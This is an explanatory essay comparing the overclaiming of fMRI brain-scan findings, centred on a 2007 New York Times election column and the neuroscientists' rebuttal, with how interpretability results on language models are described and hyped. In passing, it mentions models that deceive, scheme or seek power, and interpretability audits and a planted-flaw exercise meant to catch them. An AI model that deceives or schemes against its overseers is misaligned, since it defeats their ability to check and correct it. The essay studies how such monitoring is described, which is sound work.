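# How neuroscientists pushed back against brain-scan hype, and what AI interpretability can learn from it

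## Brain scans, readings of AI models, and what counts as an overclaim

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures human brain activity from outside the skull. The scanner detects changes in the oxygen content of the blood, which researchers use to work out which parts of the brain were busier during one task than during another. The technique dates from the early 1990s. Within fifteen years, psychologists had used it to study love, faith and moral judgement, and companies were selling it to marketers. In November 2007, the New York Times printed a column that inferred voters' feelings about presidential candidates from their brain scans, and 17 neuroscientists replied with a letter of protest. Over the following years, neuroscientists tried many other ways to curb exaggerated claims about brain scans, some aimed at their own journals and others at companies, courts and reporters.

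Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour, mostly from the computations inside it. Researchers take measurements inside a language model, match them to human concepts, and publish the results for companies, governments and reporters who want to know whether they can trust the model. These results are easy to exaggerate too. Whether the neuroscientists' remedies would help is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how brain scans and readings of AI models work.

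### How an fMRI study produces a coloured map

fMRI measures blood oxygenation, which is an indirect sign of neural activity. Neurons that fire more use more oxygen, and within a few seconds the nearby blood vessels deliver more of it than the neurons need. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, disturbs the scanner's magnetic field more after it has given up its oxygen, so a region with a fresh supply gives a slightly stronger signal. This blood response takes several seconds to build, while a neuron can fire hundreds of times in one second.

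The scanner records this signal for many small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, which usually measure a few millimetres along each side. A voxel can hold millions of neurons, and the scan gives one number for all of them. If some of those neurons fire more while others fire less, the number may hardly change.

A single reading from a voxel means little, because the whole brain is active all the time. Researchers therefore compare two conditions. A volunteer might look at faces, then houses, then faces again. For each voxel, the researchers subtract the average signal during houses from the average signal during faces. In an invented example, a voxel averages 1,012 during faces and 1,004 during houses. The difference is 8, or less than one percent of the signal, and fMRI studies usually work with differences of about that size. The resulting map depends heavily on the comparison, so subtracting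 the signal during a blank screen instead of houses would produce a different map from the same faces.

Some of these small differences are noise from head movement, breathing or the machine itself. To filter out the noise, researchers run a statistical test on each voxel. The test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if faces and houses affected that voxel equally. The researchers keep only the voxels where this probability is below a threshold, say one in a thousand. Software then shows those voxels in bright colours over a grey picture of the brain's anatomy.

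The familiar image of a brain region "lighting up" therefore shows the results of statistical tests. The colours usually show how strong the evidence is for a difference between two conditions, so a grey region may have been very active in both. The map supports a statement such as "in these volunteers, this region's blood signal was higher for faces than for houses". Inferring what a person was feeling from an active region is a further step, which neuroscientists call reverse inference.

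### How researchers read a language model

A language model turns text into numbers, puts the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next piece of text. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them all exactly, but it is hard to find out what they stand for.

In language models, most artificial neurons (units that each produce one activation) respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The hope had been that each neuron would stand for one concept, and researchers did find neurons for cars and for wheels in image models, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Language models store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition.

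A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that researchers match to a human concept. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together, written as [1, 1, 0], might mean "cat". Similarly, [1, 0, 1] might mean "chair" and [0, 1, 1] might mean "bread".

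Now suppose the model processes a sentence about a cat on a chair and the three activations come out as [1.3, 0.8, 0.5]. No single neuron gives the subject away. But the list is exactly 0.8 times the cat pattern plus 0.5 times the chair pattern, with no bread at all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this kind of unmixing when nobody knows the patterns in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features out of many:

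x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the pattern of one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training commonly rewards the SAE for keeping the sum close to the original activations and for keeping most of the f's at zero. Without the second goal, the problem would have no useful answer, because a real SAE has far more features than the layer has neurons and could rebuild the same activations in endless ways.

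The features an SAE finds have no labels, so people, or more often another AI model, read the texts on which a feature is active and write a label for it. Anthropic found over 30 million features with SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei says that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

A probe is a simpler tool, for which the researcher chooses the concept beforehand. To build a cat probe for the toy network, she collects sentences with and without cats and averages the activations for each set. If the averages are [0.8, 0.7, 0.1] and [0.2, 0.2, 0.3], the difference, [0.6, 0.5, −0.2], is her cat direction. To score a new sentence, she multiplies its activations by these three numbers and adds the results. A sentence with activations [0.9, 0.8, 0] scores 0.94 and one with [0.8, 0, 0.8] scores 0.32, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe classes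 only the first as being about a cat. Real probes work on the same principle, but they use thousands of activations, and researchers usually find the direction by a fitting procedure.

Probes became popular between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to look for grammatical categories or sentence length in a network's layers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network. This caution is fair, because a probe can find information about cats that the model never uses.

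Steering partly answers that worry, because the researcher changes the activations along a feature while the model is running and watches the output. In the toy network, she might add twice the cat pattern to the activations for a sentence about bread, changing them from [0, 0.8, 0.8] to [2, 2.8, 0.8]. If the model then starts writing about cats, the pattern has some influence on what it writes. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", turning up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers also trace chains of features, which they call circuits. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature leads to "Austin".

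### "MRI for AI"

The comparison with brain scanning runs all through Amodei's essay, which came out on 24 April 2025. He describes the field's aim as the analogue of a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He likens steering to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". His long-run hope is a "brain scan" for new models, a checkup likely to find tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with other flaws. Developers would use it as a doctor uses MRI, to diagnose, treat and then scan again. (An ordinary hospital MRI shows anatomy; fMRI uses the same kind of machine to follow activity over time.)

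Amodei's essay gives both a forecast and a company target for interpretability. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, it will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, "a true 'MRI for AI'". Anthropic's target is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He does not explain how this target fits with a forecast that starts three years later. Perhaps the target covers less advanced models or a shorter list of problems. He also leaves "reliably", "most" and "problems" undefined, which would make it hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic had met the target.

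The essay includes many caveats. After describing features and circuits, Amodei writes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". He notes that the 30 million features are probably a small fraction of the total, and that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, where he expects millions. As a first step toward practical value, he cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, though he does not report how the teams would have done without the tools, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

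He also uses the MRI comparison in his advice to governments. He argues that "AI MRI" is too undeveloped for any law to require it, and asks instead for rules that make companies disclose how they test their models. He also defends limits on chip exports to China, partly because he thinks a lead of one or two years could decide whether an "AI MRI" that essentially works arrives before the most powerful systems do.

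### What Anthropic said in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. The blog post *soup of numbers and operations* reproduces the passage on looking inside models, which Amodei compares to the way neuroscientists study animal brains by measuring and intervening. He writes that Anthropic can now identify tens of millions of features in its model Claude and has begun to use interpretability in pre-release "audits" that look for signs of deception or scheming. The passage gives no date by which such audits should be reliable.

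Interpretability has a smaller place in Anthropic's formal commitments than in the 2025 essay. The company keeps a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with deadlines. The May 2026 version included a goal, due on 1 October, under which Anthropic promised regular assessments of Claude's behaviour that would "incorporate findings from our interpretability research". On 19 October Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, included evidence from it. In the same update, it retired the goal in its current form while it reconsidered which alignment goals work best.

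The research team also changed course. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it out, so reading their written reasoning may catch less. On the team's web page, Anthropic now describes the goal as explaining models' behaviour and using that understanding "to identify problems that are hard to see from the outside".

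Neither the roadmap nor the team's page mentions the 2027 target or gives a figure for the share of problems that the tools catch. Every system card has evidence that the methods are in regular use. That does not show that they reliably detect most problems, and readers have no way to measure how close Anthropic has come to that. The company's August 2026 risk report was fairly candid about this. Its definition of misalignment, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, imagines an observer who fully understands a model, for example through "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

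### What an overclaim is, and where one can enter

An overclaim is a statement that is stronger than the evidence offered for it supports. Later evidence may still show that an overclaim was true or that an honest, well-supported claim was false. A statement can be too strong because it is too certain, is too broad (such as generalizing from one model to all models), treats a correlation as a cause, or reports a hope as an achievement. Amodei's 2027 target, for example, is not an overclaim as long as people repeat it as a target.

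It helps to know where a claim became stronger than its evidence. In an invented example, a team trains a probe on one language model, and the probe separates true from false statements about geography with 90 percent accuracy. A description of this result could overclaim at six points.

1. The inference in the paper. The team concludes that it has found how the model represents lying. Its data concern false sentences about rivers and capitals, and a false sentence need not be a lie.
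2. The abstract. The body of the paper names one model and one subject. The summary at the top speaks of "language models" and "truth".
3. The press release. The university or company announces a lie detector for AI and leaves out the 10 percent of errors.
4. The headline. An editor writes that scientists can now read an AI's mind.
5. The product. A firm sells the probe to banks as a monitor, for models and topics on which nobody has tried it.
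6. The policy argument. An official proposes to drop other safety checks because companies can scan their models for deception.

The sentence at each of the six points may fairly summarize the one before it, so the headline writer and the researcher can both feel innocent. For the same reason, no single remedy covers all six points. A peer reviewer can cut a sentence from an abstract but can't control what a newspaper prints.

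Some of these steps are easy to find in real coverage of interpretability. The first occurs when researchers label a feature, because the label is an inference. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that, on closer inspection, might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

The plainest overclaims are in headlines. The first sentence of Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, correctly reports the target as reliably detecting most model problems. The headline is broader, since one can detect a fault in a system without having decoded it. AiNews.com ran *Anthropic CEO: We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027* over an AI-generated picture of a glowing brain inside an MRI-like chamber. That headline turns a target for a set of tools into a deadline for understanding.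 Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Researchers Just Unlocked AI's Black Box* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When researchers swapped the model's internal "spider" concept for "ant", the answer changed from eight to six. This is quite good evidence that the concept influenced the answer, but it falls far short of unlocking the black box.

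Claims can also be strengthened without a journalist's involvement. In a 2026 post, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in large language models have one central concept each after all, and that the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, reports that some readers, including staff at OpenAI, saw the post as a major moment in the history of science, and the most optimistic thought interpretability was all but solved. A number of interpretability researchers thought the work was merely fine. Thezvi considers the work solid but in some ways overstated, and thinks the reaction was much more overstated. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a newsletter essay on the same claim, imagines a near-perfect "brain scan" running constantly on models in use. It also warns that Cammarata may be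 wrong and that the field is very far from a solution.

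## The 2007 election column and the letter from 17 neuroscientists

The New York Times published "This Is Your Brain on Politics", an opinion column by seven people, on 11 November 2007. Marco Iacoboni, Joshua Freedman and Jonas Kaplan worked at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Kathleen Hall Jamieson at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania. The other three worked at FKF Applied Research, a Washington company that sold marketing studies using fMRI. The presidential election was a year away, and neither party had chosen its candidate.

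### Twenty swing voters

The team had scanned 20 registered voters, ten men and ten women, who said they might vote for either party. In late summer the volunteers answered questions about their political preferences and rated the candidates. They then lay in the scanner and looked at photographs and clips of speeches, and afterwards filled out another questionnaire. Neurocritic's *This Is Your Brain on Bad fMRI Studies* (2007), a blog post from the same Sunday, reproduces the start of the column, where the authors promised "some voter impressions on which this election may well turn".

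For most of the findings, the authors showed voters a candidate, noted which brain region became active, and inferred a feeling from it. When voters saw photographs of the Republican Mitt Romney, activity increased in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. The authors concluded that he made voters anxious, at least until they saw him on video. Voters who had rated the Democrat John Edwards low showed activity in the insula, a folded-in part of the brain's surface. The authors linked the insula to disgust and concluded that negative feelings about Edwards could be quite powerful.

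The boldest interpretation was of voters who had rated Hillary Clinton unfavourably. Their scans showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the authors described as active when people feel pulled towards two different actions and must choose one. The authors wrote that these voters looked as if they were fighting "unacknowledged impulses" to like her. The Edwards scans had added little because they matched what voters had already written on a form. For Clinton, the authors used the scans to correct the form, though nothing else in the study supported doing so.

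Kaplan, Freedman and Iacoboni had been more careful in a peer-reviewed paper, whose abstract Neurocritic also prints. In that study, Democrats and Republicans looked at the faces of the 2004 presidential candidates, and the researchers compared the brain signal with how the volunteers said they felt. They also counted the anterior cingulate among the regions for cognitive control and listed the "emotional regions" separately. In the column, they treated the anterior cingulate as an emotional centre. It may be involved in both control and emotion, but then no one can tell from activity there which of the two is going on.

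The Times gave the pictures of brains more space than the text. *Brain Drain* (2007), in the Columbia Journalism Review, compared the captions with the article and found that they did not match. According to the article, Edwards provoked disgust in some voters and a sense of connection in others, but the caption mentioned only the disgust. Romney's caption mentioned voters' anxiety but left out that it died down. So the captions made stronger claims than the article, before any other newspaper had repeated them. Apart from the captions, the reviewer rather liked the piece and found it refreshing to read about a study in its authors' own words.

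### The letter of 14 November

Russell Poldrack, who worked at UCLA like Iacoboni, drafted a reply, and 16 other cognitive neuroscientists signed it. The Times printed it three days after the column. Most of the six-paragraph letter, *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre and colleagues, 2007), is about the faulty inference. The neuroscientists wrote that most brain regions take part in many mental states, so activity in one region cannot "definitively determine" whether someone is anxious or feels connected to a candidate. Their example was the amygdala, which also responds to arousal and positive emotions.

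They also complained that the results had apparently not been peer reviewed, and that the authors had not given enough detail for anyone to evaluate the conclusions. The signatories thought that only careful experimental design could avoid such problems of interpretation, and peer review is one way for outsiders to check how careful the design was. Readers of the column could not even tell which comparison produced each coloured patch.

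The signatories used the same scanners in their own work and wrote that they were very excited about brain imaging as a way to understand political decisions, so it was hard to dismiss them as people who simply disliked brain scans. But they did have an interest of their own, since people who stopped taking fMRI seriously because of newspaper coverage might also stop taking the signatories' papers seriously.

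The letter does not mention FKF, a company that sold this kind of study and employed some of the column's authors. Other critics pointed out the connection.

### Blogs, a proposed test and an editorial

Bloggers responded faster than the 17 neuroscientists and were much ruder. One post was titled *Actually that 2008 elections voter fMRI study is batshit insane* (2007). By Wednesday, Neurocritic's *This Is Your Brain on Additional Critiques* (2007) listed six further critiques, including pieces from Slate and Wired.

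The most useful came from Martha Farah, who directed the Center for Cognitive Neuroscience at the University of Pennsylvania. Farah (2007), in *This is Your Brain on Politics*, began by defending the column against two common criticisms. The first was that researchers can process brain images to show anything. Farah answered that brain images are not obviously easier to fake than other scientific evidence, and that she saw no reason to suspect the column's researchers of doing so. The second was that fMRI can never reveal how an individual feels about a politician, which she considered an open question.

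Her own doubt was that people can read almost any story into the spots on a brain image, which she compared to tea leaves. Activity in the insula might reflect disgust at Edwards, but it might also reflect thoughts of pain or a sense of unfairness. The team had also divided the data in many ways, and some findings applied only to men, to the most negative voters, to the early part of the scan or to video rather than photographs. Suppose a researcher can look at all voters, at men or at women, with photographs or video, early or late in the scan. That makes 12 ways to look at each candidate before anyone picks a brain region, and a few of them are likely to produce something that looks meaningful.

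Farah proposed that the team scan people whose attitudes everyone could agree on in advance, then interpret the scans without knowing who had been in the scanner or whose picture that person had seen. If the interpreters named the right feeling much more often than they would by guessing, there would be some reason to trust the method. She would have loved to know the result, and she thought the team might have learned something real about voters. Iacoboni published a reply the following year but did not take up the proposal in it.

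Other writers pointed to the commercial interests behind the column. Mind Hacks' *Election brain scan nonsense* (2007) noted that Iacoboni's team had been on the front page of the same newspaper in 2004 with scans of people watching campaign advertisements, and had later scanned viewers of Super Bowl commercials. The blog called all of this publicity for FKF and said that four of the company's five staff had co-written the column. The column listed only three people under FKF, so if the blog's count is right, a fourth staff member appeared under a different affiliation.

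About a week after the letter, the journal Nature published an editorial on the column. Its editors accepted that opinion pages do not normally need peer review. But they argued that the Times had used those pages to publish research results, and that many of its readers lacked the background to see how absurd some of the conclusions were. They also thought the authors' ties to FKF were only partly transparent. In a passage that CJR quotes, they called the column "a multimedia advertisement for the company's product".

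Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, pointed out a practical problem with demanding peer review. Review is slow, and commentary on an election is of little use once the election is over. The blog suggested that scientists might develop a quicker form of quality control, but didn't say who would run it. Poldrack and his colleagues had in effect done such a quick check, but only after millions of people could have read the column.

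### Iacoboni's defence

Iacoboni (2008) replied in *Brain and politics 2.0*, after an article by the science writer Michael Shermer had revived the criticism. He first accused the 17 neuroscientists of contradicting themselves. They had complained that the column lacked the detail needed to evaluate its conclusions, and he argued that without that detail they couldn't know the conclusions were unfounded, as they had claimed.

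This is a good debating point, but the two statements are compatible. A conclusion is unfounded if the reasons given for it do not support it, and those reasons were in the column. Without the data, the signatories could not know whether Romney had made these voters anxious, and they did not claim to know. Iacoboni made a similar complaint about Nature, whose editors had called some interpretations absurd and had also asked whether anyone needed a $3-million scanner to learn that Clinton should work on swing voters. He wrote that the work could not be both absurd and trivial, but one claim in the column could be absurd and another trivial.

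His argument about probability is more serious. In a rough survey, he found more than 1,000 peer-reviewed papers linking the amygdala to anxiety and fewer than 100 linking it to happiness. He argued that it would therefore be irrational to treat the two as equally likely when the amygdala is active. On this view, an active region is a "probabilistic marker" of a mental state, and the column had applied this logic to voters.

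The signatories had denied only that one can determine a feeling *definitively* from one region, which is compatible with inferring that a feeling is probable. But the column was less cautious than this defence of it. It hedged some sentences, including the one about unacknowledged impulses. Yet it described activity in the amygdala as "indicating anxiety" when voters saw the names of the parties, without saying how likely that inference was to be right. The survey is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of papers on anxiety depends partly on how often researchers choose to study it.

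Iacoboni also accused his critics of doing the same thing. John Cacioppo, one of the 17, had interpreted activity in the striatum as reward processing in a study of social isolation, though the study's design could not show that it was. Adam Aron and Poldrack had interpreted activity in a frontal region as a response to conflict. Iacoboni thought he could probably find an example for everyone who signed the letter.

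In June 2008 Poldrack conceded that most of the critics used such inferences themselves, and said that the field had to confront the problem. As an example, he cited a prominent 2001 study of moral dilemmas in which researchers had inferred emotional and rational thinking from active brain regions, although other studies had linked some of the "emotional" regions to memory and language.

The inference is still unsound when respected people make it. A journal article also usually offers it as one interpretation of a controlled experiment, whereas the column consisted of little else. But Iacoboni had reason to feel singled out. The 17 had not written to the Times about one another's papers, and readers of the letter would not have guessed that the error was so common in the signers' own laboratories.

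His last argument was that scientists who stay in the ivory tower leave the public ignorant of how science works. Many of his critics would probably agree, and they had just written to a newspaper themselves. They disagreed with him about how strong the evidence should be before scientists take it to the public. In his review *Neuropolitics*, Schreiber, a political scientist who scans brains himself, calls the episode the field's first significant controversy. He thinks it may be possible to infer from brain scans how individuals feel about candidates, but only under a complex set of conditions, which the study in the column did not meet.

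### The candidates who left voters cold

The column reported that Barack Obama and John McCain in particular failed to engage voters. By June 2008 they were the two main contenders for the presidency, but this is only weak evidence against the method.

The scans might have measured the volunteers' feelings perfectly and still predicted the nominations poorly. The volunteers were swing voters, but parties choose their candidates in primaries, where committed supporters have much more say. Voters' feelings about politicians also change, especially when they don't yet know them well, so a candidate who bored 20 undecided people in late summer could still win a nomination the next year.

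A bigger problem is that hardly any result could have counted against the column. Photographs of Obama produced little activity in regions the authors associated with thought or feeling. But when men watched him on video, they showed more activity in some regions the authors associated with positive feeling. The authors could point to the video after Obama won, and could have pointed to the photographs if he had lost.

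Econlib (2007), an economics site, proposed a bet to test one of the column's claims. The column had suggested that the usual difference between men's and women's party preferences might be less prominent in 2008. In 2004, by the site's figures, support for George W. Bush had been 4 percentage points higher among men than among women. The site asked whether anyone would bet, at even odds, that the gap in 2008 would be 2 points or less. Such a bet requires people to specify in advance which result would count against the claim, which the column never did.

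### What the letter achieved

The letter appeared only three days after the column. A rebuttal in a journal could have taken months, and the primaries might have been over by then. The letter also ran in the same newspaper as the column, so it had a chance of reaching the same readers.

The letter was less prominent than the column, which had large colour pictures and an online slide show. The letter was six paragraphs of text, published on another day. It is not known how many people read the column but missed the letter. There is also no sign that the Times amended the column. CJR's review of the episode three months later mentioned no correction, editor's note or link to the letter. Without a link, someone who finds the column in an archive would not learn from it that 17 specialists objected.

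The signatures helped readers who could not judge the argument for themselves. Few people know what the amygdala does, but anyone could see that the signatories worked at 14 universities, including Iacoboni's own, in three countries. Readers could tell from the letter that 17 experts agreed, but not how many others did. A commenter on the Neurocritic post asked who had refused to sign, and pointed out that many more people would have signed if anyone had asked them. The newspaper's rules may also limit the number of names. When Poldrack organized another letter in 2011, about a column on love for iPhones, the Times would not print a long list of signers, and Poldrack (2011) published the names on his own site in *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times*.

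Some evidence suggests that the letter helped journalists. The day after the column, CJR criticized the captions but took the brain findings more or less at face value. In February 2008, another writer for the magazine argued that the Times should not have printed the column, and cited the letter as a detailed scientific refutation. Because the two pieces had different writers, they don't show that the letter changed anyone's mind, but it did give the second writer an authority to cite that the first didn't have.

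The letter did not stop other newspapers and broadcasters, or even the same team, from making similar claims. Less than a month after the column, the Los Angeles Times printed an article by Daniel Amen, a psychiatrist whose clinic sold brain imaging, suggesting that McCain's temper and Clinton's apparent lack of authenticity might be signs of "underlying brain dysfunction". In February 2008 CNN attached sensors to eight undecided voters and told viewers that the brain knows better than the voter. FKF returned that June in The Atlantic, with the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg as its subject. According to a passage in Integral Options' *Slate* (2008), Goldberg's amygdala became active while he watched Jimmy Carter talk about Hamas, and Iacoboni asked him whether he feared the man. The column had linked the same region to much the same emotion, but as a statement rather than a question.

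During the 2010 midterm elections, CJR was thankful to report that "neuropunditry", a Slate writer's name for the genre, had not come back. It gave no reason, and the letter is only one possible explanation. Midterms have no presidential contenders to show to volunteers, and editors may have tired of the idea. The Times published the iPhone column a year later, so it had not stopped printing this kind of inference. Poldrack and his co-signers reminded the editors that some of the signers had made the same point in 2007.

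### An open letter that divided its field

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers called integrated information theory pseudoscience in another public letter. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a single whole, which implies that some very simple devices are slightly conscious. Earlier that year, researchers had presented an experiment that tested predictions of integrated information theory against those of a rival, and press reports had treated Tononi's theory as a leading one. The signatories replied that the experiment had not tested the theory's core claims. Chris Frith signed both this letter and the 2007 one.

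This time, many of the objections came from researchers and philosophers who did not believe the theory either. The philosopher David Chalmers, who thought the theory had many problems, considered the label wildly disproportionate and harmful to the whole field. In 2025 the critics published a longer case in *Nature Neuroscience*, "What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?", arguing that the theory's central claims are untestable. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute was a clash between two paradigms, and that their critics were judging one by the assumptions of the other.

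The open letter worked much better in 2007, partly because its target was different. The earlier signatories were correcting a newspaper article with a commercial interest behind it, while the later ones were attacking a research programme whose students and grants depended on its reputation. The earlier letter also rested on a fact that specialists could check. Even Iacoboni agreed that the amygdala is active in states other than anxiety, and he disputed only how much this mattered. No such fact settles whether a theory is pseudoscience, because philosophers have never agreed on a definition of the term. A long list of signatures can therefore look like an attempt to decide the question by vote.

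The order of events may also have mattered. Poldrack published his argument against reverse inference in a journal in 2006, the year before he asked anyone to sign a letter, whereas the critics of integrated information theory published their verdict first and their full argument about 18 months later.

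## Inferring a mental state from an active brain region or model feature

The neuroscientists' letter denied that one active region can "definitively determine" a feeling, but it did not say how much the region can reveal. In early 2006, almost two years before the column, Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, had broken the usual reasoning into three steps. Applied to the voters and Mitt Romney, they are:

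1. When these voters saw Romney, the amygdala was active.
2. In earlier studies, when people were anxious, the amygdala was active.
3. Therefore, these voters were anxious.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since someone may have washed it. The argument would be valid if the second premise were that the amygdala is active *only* when people are anxious, but that is false, as even Iacoboni agreed.

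Poldrack described an "epidemic" of this reasoning in fMRI papers, including his own. Many used it only to explain unexpected activity, but some based their main claim on it. One team found more activity in the striatum, which responds to rewards, when rats were nursing pups than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that nursing was more rewarding. That may be true, but anything else that activates the striatum could have produced the same scans.

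He did not want researchers to give up reverse inference altogether. An active region can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, and it can make it more probable, though not certain, that a person is in a particular mental state. Bayes' rule gives how much more probable.

### Broca's area and even odds

Let S mean that a person is in a certain mental state and A that a certain brain region is active. Bayes' rule is then:

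P(S | A) = P(A | S) × P(S) / [P(A | S) × P(S) + P(A | not S) × P(not S)]

The left side is the probability of the state, given that the region is active. The prior, P(S), is the probability of the state before anyone looks at the scan. P(A | S) and P(A | not S) are how often the region is active with and without the state. If P(A | S) is much larger than P(A | not S), the region is selective for the state.

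Most imaging studies put people in a known mental state, S, and measure P(A | S), the probability that a brain region is active in that state. These studies provide little information about P(A | not S), the probability that the region is active when people are not in that state. Estimating that requires studies of everything else people do in scanners.

Poldrack estimated both using BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted the comparisons that reported activity in a cube of tissue 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe where many researchers treat activity as a sign of language.

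| | Region active | Region not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Not language | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 19 percent of the language comparisons and 8.5 percent of the others. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5 that a task involves language should raise it to 0.69 on learning that the region is active. This multiplies the odds by about 2.3, a number called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

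Starting from even odds also favors the inference, because only 27 percent of the comparisons in BrainMap were about language. With that as the prior, the probability that a comparison activating Broca's area was about language falls to 45 percent. In the table, the region was active in 365 comparisons, and only 166 of them were about language. A person who guessed "language" whenever Broca's area was active would have been wrong more often than right.

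The size of the region matters too. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 with a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 with one 40 millimetres wide. The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often call Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so knowing only that this area was active is weaker evidence than knowing the precise location of the activity.

Another weakness was that BrainMap labelled experiments with broad types such as "language", "attention" and "memory", whereas psychologists usually want to know about something narrower. Poldrack thought that powerful reverse inferences would require a much more detailed catalogue of mental processes, which a consortium would probably have to write.

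Researchers can improve the prior by collecting other evidence. In the 2001 study of moral dilemmas, the researchers inferred emotion from brain activity, but they also timed the answers. For dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to judge the act appropriate than inappropriate. The researchers interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If that interpretation is plausible, the inference to emotion depends less on the brain activity.

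### Databases and trained classifiers

Counting studies for a single region and label required a special search. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, a tool that automated this work for the whole brain. It collects the locations where published papers report brain activity, along with the words used in those papers. Researchers can then look up, for example, how often papers that mention "pain" report activity at a given point, and how often papers that report activity there mention "pain".

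The results weakened some popular inferences. In October 2011, the Times column on iPhones inferred love from activity in the insula, the region that the 2007 column had linked to disgust. Yarkoni, in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, pointed out that the front part of the insula is active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. Even if it were active every time a person felt love, seeing it active would only about triple the probability of love, for example from 2 percent to 6. Yarkoni thought the activity more likely reflected people's attention to a ringing phone.

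A second repair is to train a classifier on known mental states. In 2008 Poldrack suggested doing this for the voter study by first recording people's brain activity while they looked at things known to cause anxiety, such as spiders, snakes and hypodermic needles. Researchers would then check whether the pattern across the whole brain, rather than in one region, matched the voters' response to Romney. This would at least replace an interpretation of amygdala activity with a classifier whose error rate has been measured.

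But the error rate holds only for the conditions of the test. A classifier that separates spiders from flowers may pick up a brain response that snakes and Romney don't produce, or one that every unpleasant picture produces. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* describes the general problem that classifiers could be very accurate for specific pictures or tasks, but there was little evidence that they worked at new research sites, with new experimental designs or in other groups of people.

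### Is the cingulate selective for pain?

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is part of the region where the 2007 column found mixed feelings about Hillary Clinton. Researchers have also linked it to pain, attention, working memory and much else. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used Neurosynth to try to settle what dACC activity indicates.

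They wrote that earlier claims about the dACC had relied on forward inference, which runs from a mental process to the activity it causes, and that only reverse inference could show what the activity meant. They looked up 21 terms in both directions. Forward inference linked every term to activity in at least some of the dACC, but reverse inference linked only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" to activity in much of it.

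Lieberman and Eisenberger then compared "pain" with "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight points in the region. They used z-scores, which measure how surprising the data would be if a word and a brain location had no connection. Pain passed their threshold at seven points, conflict at one, and the other two at none. They concluded that pain was the only one of these processes that researchers could reliably infer from dACC activity.

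Tal Yarkoni, who had created Neurosynth, disagreed on his blog. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni (2015) explained that a high z-score can make researchers confident that a link between pain and the dACC exists, but it doesn't measure how probable pain is when the dACC is active. With enough studies, even a weak link gets a high z-score.

The probability depends heavily on the prior. Only about 3.5 percent of the studies in Neurosynth mentioned "pain", while about 18 percent mentioned "motor". When Yarkoni used these frequencies as priors, the probability of pain was no higher than 10 percent in most of the dACC. "Motor" was more probable than "pain" throughout the region, even though "pain" had the higher z-score in most of it. Even in the posterior insula, where activity indicated pain better than anywhere else in the brain, the probability reached only 15 to 20 percent.

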